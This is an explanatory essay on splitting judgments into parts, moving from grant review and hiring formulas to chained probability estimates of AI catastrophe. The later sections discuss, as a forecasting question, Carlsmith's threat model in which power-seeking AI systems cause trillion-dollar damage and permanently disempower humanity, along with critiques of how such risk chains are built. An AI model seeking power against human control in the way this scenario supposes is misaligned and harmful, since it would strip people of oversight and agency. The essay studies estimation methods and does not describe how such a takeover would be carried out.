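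In 2009, NIH began asking reviewers to score five criteria as well as give an overall score. The separate scores did not close the racial gap in the overall scores. According to Lab Manager's *Preliminary Criterion Scores Do Not Help Counteract Racial Gap*, Elena Erosheva and colleagues found that Black investigators received worse average scores on all five criteria between 2014 and 2016, even after accounting for career stage, gender, degree and field. If reviewers are biased, they can bring the same bias to each criterion.

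Separate scores also leave open how to combine them. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* had reviewers score different versions of a proposal, with lower scores being better. The version with a risky research approach averaged 3.49 overall, and the version with a risky investigator averaged 2.78. Yet their averages across the five criteria were almost identical, at 2.55 and 2.57. The reviewers evidently cared more about the approach than about the investigator. An equally weighted sum would have hidden that preference, so an agency that wanted to use a formula would first have to decide whether it agreed with the reviewers.

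*Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010) compared both kinds of ratings with people's choices between pairs of options. When participants evaluated 10 colleges, combined separate ratings matched their choices better than holistic ratings did. With 60 colleges, this advantage disappeared. This result fits poorly with the view that decomposition helps most when a task is demanding, though a long list of options is demanding in a different way from a long list of attributes.

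The combined ratings also followed the colleges' listed characteristics more closely, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had built them from ratings of those same characteristics. Participants in all three experiments still preferred to give holistic ratings. The researchers suspected that an overall rating makes it easier to include appealing but illegitimate considerations. In their third experiment, on job applicants, separate ratings generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant information, which is consistent with that suspicion but doesn't prove it.

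### Formulas and experts

Studies of hiring and college admissions can compare judgments with later outcomes, which most studies of preference lack. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies that compared combining information by formula with combining it by expert judgment. With few exceptions, the experts had at least as much information as the formula, and often more. The table shows how strongly each method's predictions correlated with the outcomes.

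| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Job advancement | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | .31 | .16 |
| Grade point average | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic achievement | .47 | .46 |

For job performance, the formula's reported correlation of .44 is more than 50 percent higher than the experts' .28. But the .44 looks too high. Kuncel and colleagues list the nine samples behind it, and weighting the samples' correlations by their stated sizes gives .38. The same calculation for the experts gives .28, which matches the reported figure. With the recalculated figures, the formula's correlation is about a third higher than the experts'.

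Some of the formulas also had an unfair advantage because researchers had chosen the weights to fit the sample, so the weights partly reflected chance patterns in it. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this, and their strictest correction eliminated the formula's lead on two of the five outcomes. But in five of the nine job-performance samples, the formula weighted every score equally, so there were no weights to fit. It beat the experts in all five, with an average correlation of .32 compared with .22 for the experts.

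These studies test how to combine information, not whether to split a question. The formula and the expert both start with existing test scores, interview ratings and other records. The results therefore show that a formula usually makes better use of ratings than an expert does, but not whether an interviewer should rate five traits or give one overall impression. The main reason for the formula's advantage seems to be that experts are inconsistent and give the same information more weight for one applicant than for another. Kuncel and colleagues cite research in which a formula using an expert's own average weights predicted outcomes better than the expert did.

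Defenders of overall judgment reply that an expert can notice interactions and use facts that no formula includes. In another of Fischer's simulations, a simple sum correlated at .96 or higher with the true values when attributes interacted only in pairs, but the correlation fell to .48 when the true values depended on the product of all nine attributes. An expert who recognized such a pattern could do much better than the sum.

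In hiring and admissions, research cited by Kuncel and colleagues found that expert judgments had almost no predictive power beyond a weighted sum of the same information. Before any correction for overfitting, the formula correlated more strongly with outcomes than the experts' judgments did in 24 of Kuncel and colleagues' 25 samples. The exception was a 1964 study of 38 students, in which faculty ratings correlated at .74 with later achievement, compared with .54 for the formula. Kuncel and colleagues also consider the objection that a formula may become obsolete when a job changes. They know of no evidence that this has happened, and they argue that if it did, experts could supply new weights and leave the adding to the formula.

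Facts missing from the list of attributes are a stronger argument for an overall rating in one-off choices, where nobody has hundreds of past cases from which to learn what belongs in the formula. A car buyer who hears that a model has a faulty fuel pump should consider that even if fuel pumps aren't on the list. But the buyer can do so by adding reliability as an attribute and rating all the cars on it, without going back to an overall impression, in which the weights may shift from one car to the next.

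## What happens when AI risk is estimated as a chain of steps?

Several people have estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe by splitting it into steps. Nobody can check these estimates against a record of past AI catastrophes, the way researchers can check a hiring formula's predictions against how people later performed.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the probability that AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the funder Open Philanthropy, split this scenario into six premises, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities. The scenario involves what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also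 make plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

Superforecasters later answered the same questions for the forecasting company Good Judgment. Carlsmith reported their final medians, from May 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Premise (by 2070, assuming the earlier ones) | Carlsmith, April 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
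|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than ones that don't but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
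| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall figure given | about 5% | 1% |

Both columns show past estimates. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022, and he never put much weight on the exact figure. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the product ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

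The wording of the premises adds to the uncertainty. In a later online exchange, one critic offered to bet that the premise about incentives was already true, given how much companies were spending. Another kept an estimate of 90 to 95 percent, because some other kind of AI might be more useful by the time anyone can build APS systems. They disagreed partly about what counts as a strong incentive, which Carlsmith hadn't specified.

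The steps show where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed. The first four multiply to 13.5 percent for him and 10.4 percent for them, so both gave similar odds of a trillion-dollar disaster. Nearly all the difference comes from the last two steps, which multiply to 38 percent for him and 2 percent for them. Carlsmith regards the last step, whether losing control to AI would ruin the future's value, as largely a question of ethics, which is one reason he didn't defer to the superforecasters on it. He also found their written arguments unpersuasive and was unsure how far to trust their record on such distant questions.

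### Why the product and the overall figure differ

The superforecasters' overall figure of 1 percent is about five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. A gap like this can appear even if every forecaster multiplies correctly, because multiplying the group's medians can give a different result from multiplying each forecaster's own estimates and then taking the median. The gap therefore doesn't show by itself that the chain understated what they believed.

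Suppose one reviewer answers 90 percent on all six steps and another answers 30 percent. Averaging their answers on each step gives 60 percent, and multiplying across the six steps gives 5 percent. Multiplying each reviewer's answers first gives 53 percent and 0.07 percent, which average 27 percent. With two steps, the gap between the results of these two methods is exactly the covariance between people's answers to the two steps. If people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others, averaging first lowers the result.

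The same thing happens with real answers. Carlsmith's report had other reviewers before the superforecasters, and nine of them gave a probability for every premise. Averaging their probabilities for each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6 percent, while multiplying each reviewer's probabilities first and then averaging the nine products gives 11.2 percent.

Medians are less predictable. Suppose three forecasters estimate the probabilities of two steps. The first answers 90 and 10 percent, the second 50 and 50, and the third 10 and 90. The median for each step is 50 percent, so the medians multiply to 25 percent, but the forecasters' own products are 9, 25 and 9 percent, with a median of 9. Among the superforecasters, the gap between the product of the medians and the median overall figure changed direction. In September 2022, when they worked alone, the product was 0.9 percent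 and the overall figure was 0.3 percent. By May 2023, after they had discussed the questions, revised their answers and been joined by other superforecasters, the overall figure was higher than the product.

Comparing each person's product with their own overall estimate is more informative. The survey asked the superforecasters whether multiplying their answers gave a significantly higher or lower figure than they would have given directly. Of the 21 whose September 2022 figures Carlsmith published, 17 gave one complete set of numbers. For 13 of those 17, the overall figure matches the product almost exactly. They probably got it by multiplying, in which case it isn't a separate holistic judgment.

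The other four gave overall estimates that differed from the product of their steps. Three went higher, giving 5 percent when the product was 2.8 percent, 15 percent when it was 0.4 percent, and 5 percent when it was 0.007 percent. The fourth went lower, from 16 percent to 12 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster among the earlier reviewers, also went higher, from a product of 44 percent to an overall estimate of 65 percent, and he raised worries about multi-step estimates. Four of these five people therefore raised their answer, but five is a small sample, and a higher answer isn't necessarily more accurate.

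### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI catastrophe, argued in 2016 that people should avoid estimating risk as a chain of steps altogether. He coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making an event look improbable by listing stages it must pass through and multiplying poor estimates of their probabilities.

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him a 50 percent chance at each, for an overall chance of 1 in 64, or about 2 percent. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had survived four of the stages. Silver's figures for the last two implied a 25 percent chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent, and Trump went on to win.

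Yudkowsky suspected that Silver hadn't fully imagined how the race would look after Trump had been winning for months. Such a mistake can make an estimate far too low. Suppose a jar contains beans that are all red, all green or all blue, with equal probability. The chance of drawing six blue beans is 1 in 3, because if the first bean is blue, the rest must be too. Someone who assigns 1 in 3 to every draw and multiplies gets 1 in 729.

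Knowing the rule may not be enough, because people tend to change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave the example of cryonics, the practice of freezing people at death in the hope of reviving them. One estimate with about 30 steps put the chance that a person gets frozen and stays frozen successfully at only about 3 percent. But if that did happen, it might be because cryonics had become large and successful, which would make most of the later problems less likely too. Someone making the estimate would have to reconsider each of those problems.

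Yudkowsky also objects that chains leave out alternative routes. Carlsmith's product covers only cases in which all six premises are true. He acknowledged that someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without strong incentives, and that systems too limited to count as APS systems might still seek power. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. In an online reply to critics, though, he said only that these cases made up no more than about half the risk, which would allow a total risk of up to about 10 percent.

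Finally, people avoid extreme probabilities. If each of six steps has a 90 percent chance, the chance that all six happen is 53 percent, but a cautious forecaster who puts each step at 80 percent gets 26 percent. With 12 steps, the true figure is 28 percent and the forecaster's is 7 percent, so the error grows from a factor of two to a factor of four. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated skeptic will be tempted to list more stages. He also thinks that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to setting probabilities too low, because they have learned to distrust a figure like 90 percent.

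Silver's forecast is weak evidence that these errors are common. Events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. Market traders in 2016 could also see how Trump had won the early stages, while Silver had to consider every way he might win them. Yudkowsky chose the example after Silver's forecast had started to look bad. To show a general bias, he would need a large set of chains picked before anyone knew the outcomes.

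### Replies to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky called a cryonics estimate by the programmer Jeff Kaufman an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman agreed that people can misuse the method. But in a reply added to Yudkowsky's post, he said that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps going well, and that he had left out other routes because he thought the one he estimated was far more likely. He also objected to the suggestion that he was a motivated skeptic, saying that he wanted cryonics to work and that friends had mostly convinced him it might, until he worked through the steps. He asked for more examples of how the approach performs before anyone called it a fallacy.

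Kaufman's defense is mathematically sound, since multiplying probabilities is valid when each is properly conditional. Yudkowsky has identified ways to get those probabilities wrong, but the name "fallacy" makes it tempting to reject a chain without showing which probability is wrong. Calling the probabilities conditional doesn't make them right, either. When the blogger Bentham's Bulldog more recently made a staged argument about AI risk, a critic replied that telling yourself you are conditioning on earlier stages doesn't remove the danger.

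Some forecasters defend chains on practical grounds. One commenter who took part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters used them all the time. Another forecaster suggested that they help with geopolitics because people overestimate the chance that an early warning sign will lead to a dramatic event, and asking what else would have to happen lowers that estimate. Carlsmith likewise points out that people who forecast an outcome directly can overlook how many things it requires.

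He tried to check his result by rewriting the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again gave about 5 percent. He also restated both versions in terms of avoiding catastrophe and got about 95 percent. These checks provide limited reassurance because he deliberately kept the numbers consistent and, as he admits, had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

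Reluctance to give extreme probabilities can also inflate an estimate. Suppose an event can happen by any of six independent routes, each with a true probability of 2 percent. The chance of at least one happening is 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11 percent. If a forecaster puts each route at 5 percent because 2 percent seems too confident, the estimate rises to 26 percent. A person who wants an event to look likely can therefore keep adding routes, just as a skeptic can keep adding stages. People seldom do this calculation explicitly. More often, they say that something could go wrong in many ways and let the listener conclude that it probably will.

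### Do the reviewers' answers show a bias?

One analyst looked for signs of bad conditioning in the answers of Carlsmith's earlier reviewers. The six premises form 15 pairs, and in 13 of them, reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability tended to give the other a higher probability too. If the correlations were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, 13 or more would be positive only 0.4 percent of the time. The analyst warned against trusting that figure, because the correlations all come from the same few people and so aren't independent.

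Nate Soares, one of the most pessimistic reviewers, had given single probabilities that each covered several premises. The analyst divided these into equal high probabilities for each premise, which makes Soares look uniformly pessimistic and pushes the correlations upward.

Even a solid pattern could be explained without bad conditioning. Someone who thinks institutions usually fail will expect companies to deploy dangerous systems and governments to respond badly, and will give both steps high probabilities even after conditioning perfectly. An optimist will give both low ones. The correlations are a good reason not to average the steps before multiplying. But they describe how opinions vary between people, so they can't show that any reviewer made a conditioning mistake within their own chain and got a product that is too low.

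### What has to go right

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, called the 5 percent estimate "much too low" and gave his own figure of more than 77 percent. His main objection was that survival requires many things to go right, so multiplying the probabilities along the chain should give the chance of survival rather than of catastrophe. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, Carlsmith treats catastrophe as requiring all of six conditions, while Soares thinks any one of several conditions can cause it.

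Eli Lifland, a forecaster whose six answers multiplied to 30 percent, made a related criticism. He compared the problem to a strategy board game, where players look for positions from which they are likely to win. For AI, that would be a position in which nobody is going to deploy a system that disempowers humanity. Carlsmith's premises instead prompt people to picture a particular system or group of systems taking over, which makes it hard to account for how many companies and governments could build one. If 20 of them each had an independent 95 percent chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all 20 would avoid it would be only about 36 percent.

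Carlsmith replied that asking how humanity reaches a good future is too broad, because it includes human misuse of AI, mediocre outcomes and risks unrelated to AI. He accepted that his report could have stressed the need for a state in which no one deploys such systems. Lifland agreed that unrelated risks were out of scope but still thought it important to ask which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

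Reframing the question can't change the right answer, since the probabilities of catastrophe and of avoiding it must add up to 1, but it can change which way people err. If survival takes six steps that each truly have a 90 percent chance, the risk is 47 percent. A forecaster who cautiously puts each step at 80 percent estimates the risk at 74 percent. The bias that Yudkowsky describes then makes catastrophe look too likely, so someone who distrusts Carlsmith's chain for this reason should be just as wary of a long list of things that must go right. The 20 builders in the example copy one another's methods and face the same regulators. If their outcomes tend to go together, the chance that all of them avoid disaster is higher than 36 percent.

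### Uncertainty about each step

In a 2022 essay, Froolow criticized the use of a single number for each step. People are unsure what the right numbers are, and Froolow wanted the final estimate to reflect that uncertainty. Froolow combined people's answers on steps much like Carlsmith's into many synthetic forecasts. The risk was below 1 percent in about a third of these forecasts and above 35 percent in 7.6 percent of them.

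The earlier example of 90 and 30 percent can be applied to six steps, each equally likely to have either value, independently of the others. The average product is then 5 percent, the same as multiplying six averages of 60 percent. Independent uncertainty therefore doesn't change the average risk, but it does make the risk very uneven. About two-thirds of the combinations give 2 percent or less, and one in 64 gives 53 percent. If all six steps share the same value, the average is 27 percent, so the average depends much more on how the uncertainties are related than on how large they are.

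The essay's headline figure was only 1.6 percent, because it summarized the forecasts with the geometric mean of odds. This method converts each probability into odds, takes the geometric mean and converts the result back. A simple average of the same forecasts gave 9.65 percent. Froolow's critics argued about which average should guide a decision.

Suppose you know that your chance of winning a bet is either 1 percent or 49 percent, with equal probability. The simple average is 25 percent, and the geometric mean of odds gives 9 percent. The bet pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. At 25 percent it gains $5 on average, so it is worth taking, but at 9 percent it seems to lose $11. One critic used this kind of example to argue for the simple average. The argument is right for a single person's bets, because you will win a quarter of such bets in the long run.

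Combining forecasts from different people is harder. Another commenter thought the geometric mean of odds was a reasonable default for this, and felt that Froolow's data were closer to a collection of opinions than to objective probabilities of different worlds. Froolow had only a weak preference for the method and cared more about the distribution, which, according to the essay, should change how funders spend their money.

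The critic doubted that a spread of probabilities is useful by itself. A 10 percent chance of drawing a dangerous ball might come from two equally likely urns with risks of 1 and 19 percent. It might also come from a 10 percent chance of an urn with a 99.1 percent risk and a 90 percent chance of one with a 0.1 percent risk. If a funder can only make the draw from a given urn safer, the value of doing so depends heavily on which urn it is. If the funder can influence the choice of urn, they can do more good in the second case, because almost all the danger comes from one urn.
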